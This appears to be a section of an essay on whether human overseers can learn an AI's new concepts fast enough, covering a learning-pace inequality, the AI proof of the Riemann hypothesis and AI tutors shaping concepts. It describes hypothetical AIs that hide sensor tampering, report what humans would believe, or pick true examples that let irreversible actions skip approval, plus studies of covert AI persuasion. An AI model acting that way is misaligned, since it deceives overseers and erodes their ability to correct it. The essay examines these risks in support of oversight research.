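Tests on people are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest developing a method with language models as substitute learners before testing it on people. But the choice of substitute affects the result. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, mainly because the stronger one already predicted well without them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such substitutes can bypass the explanation. If a substitute scores well without needing the explanation, its score is poor evidence that a person would learn from it.

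## Working out whether people can learn fast enough

A prediction test can show that one person has learned one concept. But the AI system keeps acquiring concepts, so overseers also have to learn fast enough to keep up.

### Why training an AI may be cheaper than explaining it

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that people may not learn fast enough. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People judge its plans from the camera footage the AI predicts. But a plan could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train the AI to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

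People have to supply the correct answers for this training, so it can cover only situations they understand. Suppose the AI knows of a physical effect in transistors that can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. If the AI has learned to say whatever a human observer would believe, it can answer every training question correctly and still fail to report an attack that uses this effect.

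One remedy is to extend what people understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to think ordinary science could keep up with an AI that learns extremely quickly, but other AI systems might help people do science faster and on a larger scale. For the sake of argument, they assume these systems work well and report their findings honestly.

They object that this could take too much computation. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to make its predictions slightly better. These adjustments don't have to make sense to anyone, whereas people change their minds through arguments, observations and experiments. The two processes may therefore need very different amounts of effort to acquire the same knowledge. For example, developers who insisted on a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might need far more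 computation than those who only trained a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method with even one plausible way to fail. They are not predicting that people will fall behind, and they accept that either process could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge.

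"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" next considers using gradient descent to improve people's own picture of the world. In this fallback, called imitative generalization, a computer searches possible changes to that picture for the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. But the picture that predicts best may not include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict what the camera would show but not say whether the diamond was still in the vault.

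Christiano and colleagues' partial reply is that people may recognise a correct account much faster than they could discover it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules of our universe. But if aliens gave us a program that simulates it, people who could watch the program run might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. The right match could be obvious once they found it.

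People did something like this when they learned to tell male from female eyes after a network had shown it was possible. Christiano and colleagues still don't consider the reply a solution, because they can't describe how people would recognise the right match for whichever AI they are given. Even a few years could be too long, since developers may have replaced the AI by the time people understand it.

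### A rough inequality

Christiano and colleagues measure cost in computation, but overseers may run out of study time first. A rough inequality gives the condition for keeping pace:

N × h ÷ k ≤ H

- N is the number of new concepts overseers need each year.
- h is the number of hours one person takes to learn one concept.
- k is the number of specialists, who divide the concepts equally among themselves.
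- H is the number of hours each specialist can study in a year.

The following figures are invented. If overseers need to learn 400 concepts a year and split them equally among four specialists, each specialist has 100 to learn. At five hours per concept, that takes 500 hours a year, about a quarter of a full-time job. If each specialist can study for that long and no longer, they just keep pace.

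Suppose N doubles every year. In the second year, each specialist would need 1,000 hours. A tutor that halved h to two and a half hours would bring this back to 500, but a year later the specialists would be short of time again. A tutor that cut h tenfold, to half an hour, would let the four specialists learn 4,000 concepts a year. N would reach that number log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years after the first year.

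The table shows how much time the same improvements would buy if N grew in other ways, starting from 400.

| Growth in N | Halving h buys | Cutting h tenfold buys |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Rises by 400 every year | 1 year | 9 years |
| Rises by 10% every year | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| Stays at 400 | No limit | No limit |

Faster teaching therefore helps far more if N grows slowly. Doubling the number of specialists or their study time has the same effect as halving h.

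The inequality leaves out forgetting. If each concept needed half an hour of revision a year, a specialist who studies 500 hours a year could maintain at most 1,000 concepts, with no time left to learn new ones. Even a constant N would eventually be too much unless old concepts went out of use. The inequality also assumes that someone has already found each concept and put it into a form that people can learn.

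### Hours per concept

There is no good estimate of h for machine-only concepts. For human concepts close to what the learner already knows, h can be very small. The programmers who learned the Trio library without AI had at most about five minutes for each concept and still did fairly well on the quiz. But nobody retested them later, and human programmers wrote Trio.

A 2023 study by Koedinger and colleagues suggests that choosing people who learn quickly would reduce h less than one might expect. They analysed records of students practising with educational software and found that students started with very different levels of knowledge but improved at remarkably similar rates with each opportunity to practise.

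Suppose the five hours in the example consist of ten practice cases of 30 minutes each. If Koedinger's result applied to overseers, a quick learner would still need nearly as many cases as anyone else who started from the same point. Someone who already knew related concepts would start further ahead and need fewer, so an organisation choosing overseers would do better to look for relevant knowledge than for general quickness.

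The result doesn't set a limit on how fast people can learn. The software already gave students feedback and repeated practice, but a better tutor might help everyone learn more from each case or spend less time on it. The students were learning school and college subjects, and rates could vary more for a concept that nobody can explain in words, because some people may never notice what the examples have in common.

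The US Navy's Digital Tutor is probably the strongest known case of faster learning. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it to train sailors as information technology specialists. After a few months with the tutor, new sailors solved technical problems better than sailors with years of experience.

The comparison exaggerates the speed-up, because experienced sailors spend most of their time working, and much of that work teaches them nothing new. Still, the result shows that a very good course can replace a lot of ordinary experience. Its developers studied expert human tutors and built the tutors' methods into the software, and the sailors trained full-time. For a machine-only concept, there would be no human expert to study. Even if a similar tutor cut h tenfold, annual doubling of N would cancel the gain in 3.3 years.

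How an AI reaches its conclusions may also affect h. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, measuring how similar two proofs are by which earlier results they cite. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge when the proposition was complex. If the same is true elsewhere, overseers would find AI reasoning least familiar in the hardest cases. A proof that uses known results in an unusual way may still contain no new concept, so the study is a reason to expect a larger h but not necessarily a larger N.

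### Could faster learning feed on itself?

A single cut in h gives people a fixed amount of extra time, but repeated cuts might let them keep pace for longer. Northcutt and colleagues, who compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, call this possibility recursive human self-improvement. They say it requires that the technology improve people's abilities, that people with better abilities use the technology better, and that this better use lead to consistent further gains.

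Their experiment showed that an hour of AI tutoring raises scores, so it tests only the first condition. They expect the gains to grow as models improve, but that growth would come from better technology rather than from people getting better at using it.

To test the second condition, researchers could give one group several weeks of AI tutoring and another group the same material from books, then have both groups learn an unrelated subject with the AI. If the first group learned faster, it would have become better at learning with AI. Testing the third condition would take several rounds of this. The trials in schools give some reason for doubt. Students in Tennessee seldom asked their tutor for help, even after mistakes, and students using Khanmigo became better at getting answers out of it.

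If N doubled every year, h would have to halve every year with the same specialists and study time. Starting from five hours, h would be about nine minutes after five years and 18 seconds after ten. Nobody can learn a difficult concept in 18 seconds, because reading one example would take longer. Self-reinforcing improvement could therefore let people keep up with slow growth in N, or with fast growth for a few years, but not with annual doubling for long.

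### Dividing the concepts among specialists

An organisation can also hire more overseers. In the example, eight specialists could learn 800 concepts in the time it takes four to learn 400. But this works only if each specialist can do the job knowing only their own share of the concepts.

In a 2009 paper on the burden of knowledge, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. He found that inventors were starting later, specialising more narrowly and working more in teams. A team can use far more knowledge than any one member has, but its members have to spend time explaining things to one another.

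An overseer may need several concepts at once to judge a plan. If four specialists each know a different quarter of the concepts, and a plan depends on three concepts picked at random, the chance that one of the specialists knows all three is about 4 × (¼)³, or 6%. If the concepts are split among 40 specialists instead, the chance is about one in 1,600. Giving related concepts to the same specialist would improve these odds, but the most dangerous plans may combine ideas from distant fields.

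Several specialists could discuss the plan, provided they realise that their concepts are connected. A flaw may be visible only to someone who sees how one concept affects another. The organisation could reduce this risk by teaching each concept to more than one person. If r specialists learn each concept, the inequality becomes

N × h × r ÷ k ≤ H

With r = 2, the organisation needs twice as many specialists. If everyone has to know everything, r equals k and the two cancel, so hiring more people doesn't help. In the example, each person could learn only 100 of the 400 concepts.

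Specialists can divide a task much more easily when they can check each part separately. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes an example from mathematics. Alessandro Masullo claimed, in a 940-page argument, to have proved a famous conjecture without AI. About 90 people and their AI coding agents translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the conjecture itself. No such language exists for a plan to run a company or a laboratory, so its overseers would have to decide for themselves how the parts fit together.

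### How many concepts overseers need

The number of concepts an AI acquires could be much larger than N, because overseers don't need to understand everything it does. In the vault example, they need a reliable answer about whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the honest answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering would work. The new physics of transistors would then not count toward N.

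The answer has to be honest, but Christiano and colleagues had no reliable way to ensure that, which is why they considered teaching people more science. People might need many new concepts while they develop and test a truthful reporting system, and few once they can trust it. An overseer could also refuse any plan they don't understand, which keeps N low but loses the benefit of the good plans they refuse, much as restricting an image classifier to human concepts lowers its accuracy.

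N may not keep doubling either. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a mathematical model of an AI that generates candidate discoveries, checks them and retrains on those that pass. Some discoveries are much less likely to turn up than others, so the AI finds the easy ones first and later ones cost more. Under certain assumptions about how rare the hard ones are, the total cost of D different discoveries grows in proportion to

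D^α, with α greater than 1

If α were 2, an AI would need four times as much total computation to make twice as many discoveries. If total computation doubled every year, discoveries would grow by only about 41% a year. If N grew at that same rate, halving h would gain two years instead of one, and cutting it tenfold would gain 6.6 years.

This gives some reason to expect N to grow more slowly than computing power, but it isn't enough to predict how fast N will grow. Avestimehr and colleagues assume a fixed pattern of easy and hard discoveries, but a better model may find discoveries easy that were hard for earlier ones. The number of discoveries can also differ from the number of new concepts, because an AI could make a thousand discoveries with one new concept or need several new concepts for a single discovery.

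A better concept can also replace several older ones. Newton's law of gravity let people explain falling objects, tides and the orbits of planets with one concept. If one concept that takes 20 hours to learn can replace ten that take five hours each, learners save 30 hours. Overseers should therefore look for a smaller set of good concepts before trying to learn everything on the AI's list, although finding such a set is slow, as it has been in mathematics.

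### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A recent case in mathematics shows that people can check a result without understanding it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose only factors are 1 and themselves. The primes look irregular, but mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the actual distribution of primes never strays too far from this prediction.

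On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, but the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed this one the next day.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, also completed on 21 November. It covered all 175,187 files and confirmed that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written program found no errors either. Rubinstein also shows the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

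To be confident of the result, a mathematician therefore had to understand five statements and have good reason to trust the checking programs. Nobody had to understand the 17 million lines. Lean has exact rules for what counts as a proof, so N in the inequality was tiny for the question of whether the hypothesis is true.

Understanding why the theorem is true is much harder. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

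### What mathematicians have learned since

Mathematicians made quick progress on a shorter version. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the readable one has about 300,000. The difference shows that the shortest account of an idea is not necessarily the easiest to learn.

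They have also learned the broad route of the proof. Rubinstein directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two estimates that follow from published theorems. It works through the simplest case of the construction in full, but it derives the main inequality from 13 further statements that it does not prove outright. Lean has checked the whole result, so there is no doubt that the hypothesis is true, but readers of the guide still have to take those statements on trust. A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which Claude drafted under his direction, likewise lists the steps it assumes without proof.

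It is less clear how much of the proof is conceptually new. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's deep search. Zador is not a mathematician and based the comparison on an automatic analysis of the Lean code. Alpöge's announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, describes a plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, one of them already "new and shocking". If Zador is right, experts may have few new concepts to learn, and the main difficulty is finding the important steps among millions of routine ones. Alpöge has also said that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the problem. If so, the proof may not be easy to understand until someone invents them.

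Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a more general version of the hypothesis for families of number systems, although its result depends on three published theorems. McBurnett notes that AI did much of the work behind all of these follow-ups. The extension therefore doesn't show that people could have done it themselves, though using a method on a new problem is normally good evidence of understanding.

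De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. Whether an argument that gives no insight counts as a proof is partly a question of definition. An overseer can rely on the computer check to know whether the theorem is true, but would need the insight to judge whether an AI is using the method sensibly in a new setting, where no such check exists.

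The case gives some support to the idea that recognising an answer is faster than discovering it. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and within two weeks mathematicians had a rough outline of how the proof works. Human experts have also unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But mathematicians have only an outline of the newer proof, and nobody knows how long it will take them to understand the rest.

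The Riemann hypothesis also attracts far more attention than most AI results will. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. In October, OpenAI had released hundreds of solutions to open problems at once, and far fewer experts are available for each of those.

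Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted this kind of backlog in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), three months before the Riemann proof. He divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. If AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the others, proofs pile up in between. A database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI submissions, many of which no expert had volunteered to check.

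The final stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Mathematicians replace the first proof of a result with the right one, state the result in its natural generality and connect it to related results. This reduces N and h for everyone who learns the subject later. Tao expects AI to help least at this stage, because it requires broad agreement among people.

AI can already help with explanations, but the quality is mixed. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the interesting ones. More polished AI writing may also lack the signs that human authors tend to leave where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which readers use to judge where to slow down. A very smooth text can be easy to read but hard to learn from. An AI tutor could restore some of this useful difficulty by stopping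 at the crucial step and asking the reader to attempt it.

More people might do this work if it brought them more recognition. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. The benefit could be large because one good explanation saves time for every later reader. If a specialist spent 100 hours on an explanation that cut h from five hours to three, 50 readers would together save as much time as it took to write. If only four specialists read it, they would save eight hours in total, so organisations that oversee similar AI systems would gain a lot by sharing their lessons.

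### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

Developers could also slow the growth of N. They could agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit once overseers catch up.

If such limits made N double every two years instead of every year, a tenfold cut in h would give overseers 6.6 years instead of 3.3. A pause that kept N constant would let overseers catch up even without a better tutor, as long as they could learn and remember more in a year than they needed to.

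Any such limit needs a measure of the model's ability. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate, but it doesn't count the concepts that overseers lack. One model's plans could be much harder for people to judge than another's, even if both models have the same perplexity. For human-legible oversight, tying each limit to a test of the overseers would be more useful, such as whether they can predict the model's decisions and catch its errors in new cases. Developers would then have a strong reason to invest in teaching, since they could not pass the limit until people had learned enough.

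## Preventing an AI teacher from choosing people's concepts for them

If developers had to wait for their overseers to learn new concepts, they would want the fastest teacher available. For a concept that only machines have, that teacher may be the AI system the overseers are supposed to judge. The system could then influence their judgment by choosing which lessons to give, even if everything it said were true.

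### Shaping a concept with true examples

A teacher decides what to teach and what to leave out. An overseer who spends a month learning how an AI saves computing time may learn nothing that helps them notice it collecting passwords it doesn't need. The teacher also picks the examples, and learners tend to treat these as typical. Someone who learned "deception" from a dozen outright lies may not recognize it in a report that omits the one failed test.

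A teacher can also leave a distinction unnamed, which makes it harder to bring up. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that AI models trained on human text can make other ways of framing a social issue seem less plausible or less noticeable. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found a similar effect among people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only those the assistant offered.

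An AI teacher can choose people's concepts for them without anyone intending it. For instance, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero saw only concepts that another network had been able to learn.

Examples also determine where a learner draws a concept's boundary. Suppose an organisation requires a person to approve any irreversible action by its AI. Everyone agrees that an action is reversible if engineers can undo it within 20 days and irreversible if undoing it would take 40 days or more, but nobody has settled the cases in between. Two tutors each teach a learner the word "irreversible" using past actions, and label every example correctly. Each learner then draws the line halfway between the longest undo time among the reversible examples and the shortest among the irreversible ones.

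| | Reversible examples | Irreversible example | Learner's line | Verdict on a 30-day case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tutor | 1 day, 2 days | 40 days | 21 days | Irreversible |
| Second tutor | 1 day, 20 days | 100 days | 60 days | Reversible |

If an action would take 30 days to undo, the first learner asks for approval and the second lets it through. The second learner would also let through a 50-day action, which everyone agrees is irreversible, even though none of the examples it saw were false. An AI trained to finish tasks with few interruptions might gradually come to favour the second set of examples without intending to mislead.

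Better examples would prevent the mistake about the 50-day action. But no set of agreed examples can settle the 30-day case, because people haven't decided it yet.

### Whether a concept has a neutral extension

The organisation could ask the AI to extend the concept to the unsettled cases, but one reply to Christiano and colleagues' work on the guarded diamond argues that the AI could not do this neutrally. In their approach, people ask the AI only for facts and decide for themselves whether they like the plan. But a plan may lead to a situation so strange that people would have to revise their concepts before they could describe it. How they revised them would depend on what they cared about, and answers to factual questions about ordinary situations don't show what that is.

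Suppose a plan would turn an object into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, so most people would say the diamond was still there. A mirror-image dog might look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. Whether the change matters depends on what people want from a diamond and a dog. An AI that had learned "healthy" only from ordinary dogs would have no neutral way to decide whether the word still applied.

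One objection is that another factual question, such as whether the dog will be able to eat, would reveal the problem, but this works only if someone thinks to ask it. Another objection is that the AI could answer "unclear" whenever a case is unfamiliar. But every case is unfamiliar in some respect, so the AI would need to know which differences people care about, or it would flag many harmless plans. The people who made the argument looked for a formal proof that safe extension is impossible and didn't find one. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that an AI can decide where a concept's boundary lies from facts alone.

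The argument is much weaker for concepts with an outside standard. The rules of chess define a win, so if AlphaZero and a grandmaster differ on whether an attack is strong enough to justify a sacrifice, they can play out the position many times and see who wins. AlphaZero can therefore extend the concept to new positions without any other information about what people value.

Even in chess, the learner's purpose matters a little. A sacrifice that wins with perfect play may be a bad idea for someone with two minutes left on the clock, so "a good sacrifice" could cover different moves for AlphaZero and for a person. Many of the concepts overseers need combine measurable facts with human judgment. For example, engineers can measure how long an action takes to undo, but only people can decide how long is too long.

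### Learning from the system under review

A teacher can't pass on a concept it lacks. An overseer who learned every relevant concept from one AI may therefore miss the dangers the AI misses, even if the AI is honest and teaches well.

Suppose an AI misses 100 out of 1,000 dangerous plans, and an overseer catches 800 of the 1,000. If the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the overseer should catch about 80 of the 100 plans the AI missed, so about 20 get past both. An overseer who learned from the AI might also catch 800 overall but only 30 of those 100, so 70 get past both.

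The two overseers would have the same overall score. To tell them apart, an organisation would need to test them on plans the AI had misjudged, and it couldn't rely on that AI to find those plans.

### AI and people's opinions

Most recent experiments on AI's influence measure opinions, which are different from concepts. Someone can turn against the death penalty without changing what they mean by the term.

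*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues, which included standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some had an AI assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side, and they moved towards its position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, so seeing the suggestions was apparently enough to cause it.

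Open argument can have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

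The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters.

The share of those claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. But among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

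*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

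| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One reason the hidden persuasion had a small effect is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people in that group. But the estimated effect on those who did hear its argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. People also rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased than the normal chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

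An AI tutor could slant a subject without waiting for a chance to raise it, because the lesson is already about that subject. A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks is therefore a better guide to teaching. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. Attitudes in the first group ended 0.168 standard deviations more positive, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hidden slanting. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations of the difference remained. A slanted lesson may have more influence than slanted remarks in passing, though this test also measured opinions rather than concepts.

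### AI's words in human speech

People also seem to be picking up words that AI uses often. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, words such as "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. One analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened without the model.

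*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in most AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise in "delve". Many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022, so the paper doesn't confidently attribute the change to AI.

Either way, this is evidence about which words people use. People knew what "meticulous" meant before ChatGPT, so those who now say it more often haven't necessarily learned a new concept. But the evidence does suggest that a word introduced by an AI could spread well beyond the people the AI taught.

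### Narrowing and lock-in

If many people learn from the same AI, they may come to think about fewer things. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the ideas people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with broad categories branching into specific ideas. They then scored diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen ideas were, from 0 for identical ideas to 1 for completely unrelated ones. In a tree of a million ideas, the score is 0.5 if the smallest category containing both ideas typically holds 1,000.

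Over the year, the range of moral, political and religious ideas narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. At each of the three model updates available for study, the trend in diversity turned downwards. Among the most active users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The people using the site, or their reasons for using it, may also have changed when the model did. The data show which ideas people mentioned, so they come closer to measuring concepts than opinion polls do, but they don't show which cases people included in a concept and which they left out.

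Qiu and colleagues also describe how a group could become stuck on a false belief. Users tell an AI what they believe, developers train the AI on what users say, and users then treat its answers as independent confirmation. The same evidence goes round the loop and gains weight each time. In their mathematical model, the group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

- N − 1 is the number of people using the AI, which is itself the Nth member of the group.
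- λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief.
- λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's belief.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the result is 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, it is 4, so each pass through the loop multiplies the weight of the old beliefs by four. Evidence from new observations builds up much more slowly and soon makes almost no difference.

The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because people usually give less weight to each voice as a group grows, and the model leaves out fact-checking. The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model, and in each simulation the group moved to one extreme of the debate. This is weak evidence about real people, who can draw on their own experiences.

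Even accurate AI could narrow what people know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) analyses an economic model in which good personal advice reduces people's effort to learn for themselves. In the model, if their effort falls far enough, the general knowledge they share eventually disappears. Overseers who rely on an AI's advice could similarly lose the concepts they need to check it, even if it never misleads them.

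### People who kept an AI's boundary

The most direct evidence on concepts comes from a slightly older paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample showed the disease if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest, if it had more light cells. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation above the pictures. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which 40% of the cells had the colour that indicated disease.

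The researchers later switched the AI off. The table shows how often people misjudged the 40% samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped using it. They also applied the AI's category boundary to samples they had never seen, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI put 74% of these samples in the category its error favoured, while people who hadn't yet used it put 53% there. Around 80% of participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

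This AI gave false labels, so the experiment doesn't show that true examples alone could do the same. Some people may also have been slow to start examining the pictures again, but that doesn't easily explain the answers on the evenly mixed samples, where looking more carefully wouldn't have revealed a right answer.

### How human teachers differ

Human teachers and textbooks also shape concepts, by choosing examples and leaving things out. A national textbook can give a whole generation the same idea of what counts as a revolution. It would be unreasonable to demand that an AI tutor have no influence on its students' concepts.

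The comparison still favours human teachers in some respects. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged whether the average expression in groups of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. "Sad" was the right answer half the time, but the first participants chose it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad, because favouring the more common answer helped it predict noisy data. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it classified every group as sad.

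New participants gave their own answers and then saw the network's. They had called 49.9% of the groups sad beforehand, but averaged 56.3% while working with the network and reached 61.4% by the end. People who saw other people's answers did not drift this way. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, people still drifted, but less, so the label "AI" had some effect beyond the answers themselves.

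An AI tutor can also reach far more people. A schoolteacher with 150 new students a year would teach 6,000 in a 40-year career, and a popular AI could teach that many in an hour. Human teachers have different habits and gaps, so their former students are unlikely to all miss the same thing. A textbook teaches every reader the same thing, but critics can examine it. An AI's lessons vary from one conversation to the next, and perhaps only the student will ever read them. An AI may also teach people the concepts they use to evaluate AI, whereas textbook writers seldom teach the people who will inspect their own work.

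### Keeping control of the lessons

One safeguard is to use several unrelated teachers. If three tutors each independently omit an important concept 10% of the time, all three will omit it only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they are copies of one another. Northcutt and colleagues found that tutors from the same company teach alike, so an organisation should choose models from different developers and include human teachers where it can. Even these teachers may share gaps if they learned from similar data.

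The support for this safeguard is mostly theoretical. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that replacing several specialised AI sources with a single global one makes people worse at learning about at least one aspect of the world. A more practical benefit is that disagreements between teachers reveal cases people need to settle. If the organisation had compared the two tutors' students on the 30-day action, it would have found that its rule was incomplete.

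Tests against outside facts have better support. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's judgement improved when they worked with an accurate AI, so the aim is to find out whether the AI teacher is accurate. But giving learners a standard to check against isn't enough. The people judging cell samples knew the rule and could see the cells, and many still repeated the AI's error. An organisation would therefore have to test learners regularly on cases with known answers and show them their mistakes.

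For some concepts, researchers can compare the lesson with what happens inside the model. Suppose an AI teaches that it rejects plans because they are irreversible. Researchers could change its internal activity so that it represents a plan as reversible, then see whether the AI still rejects it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyme experiment shows that such changes can work, though not reliably. This check can expose a false account of how the AI decides. Finding what the lessons leave out is harder, because researchers would have to search for concepts that affect the AI's decisions but never appear in its teaching.

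People can also choose the curriculum themselves. They might start from past accidents, or from questions they want answered before approving a plan, and ask the AI to teach them what is relevant. *Borrowed or kept?* describes writing software that enforces a similar order. The software hides the AI's output until the user has submitted a position and an outline, then shows it beside the user's work. This at least preserves a record of what the person thought first.

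However, thinking first may not be enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had practised alone made the AI's error as often as other participants once it began advising them. People also can't request a concept they have never heard of, so the AI will have to suggest some topics. People can then decide which to study and where to draw the concepts' unsettled boundaries.

Warning people takes less work, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* used the same cell-sample task and found that warnings help. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings did not reduce the effect of the bias. The results may differ because someone who distrusts a diagnosis can look at the cells again, while someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to check the assistant's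 suggestions.

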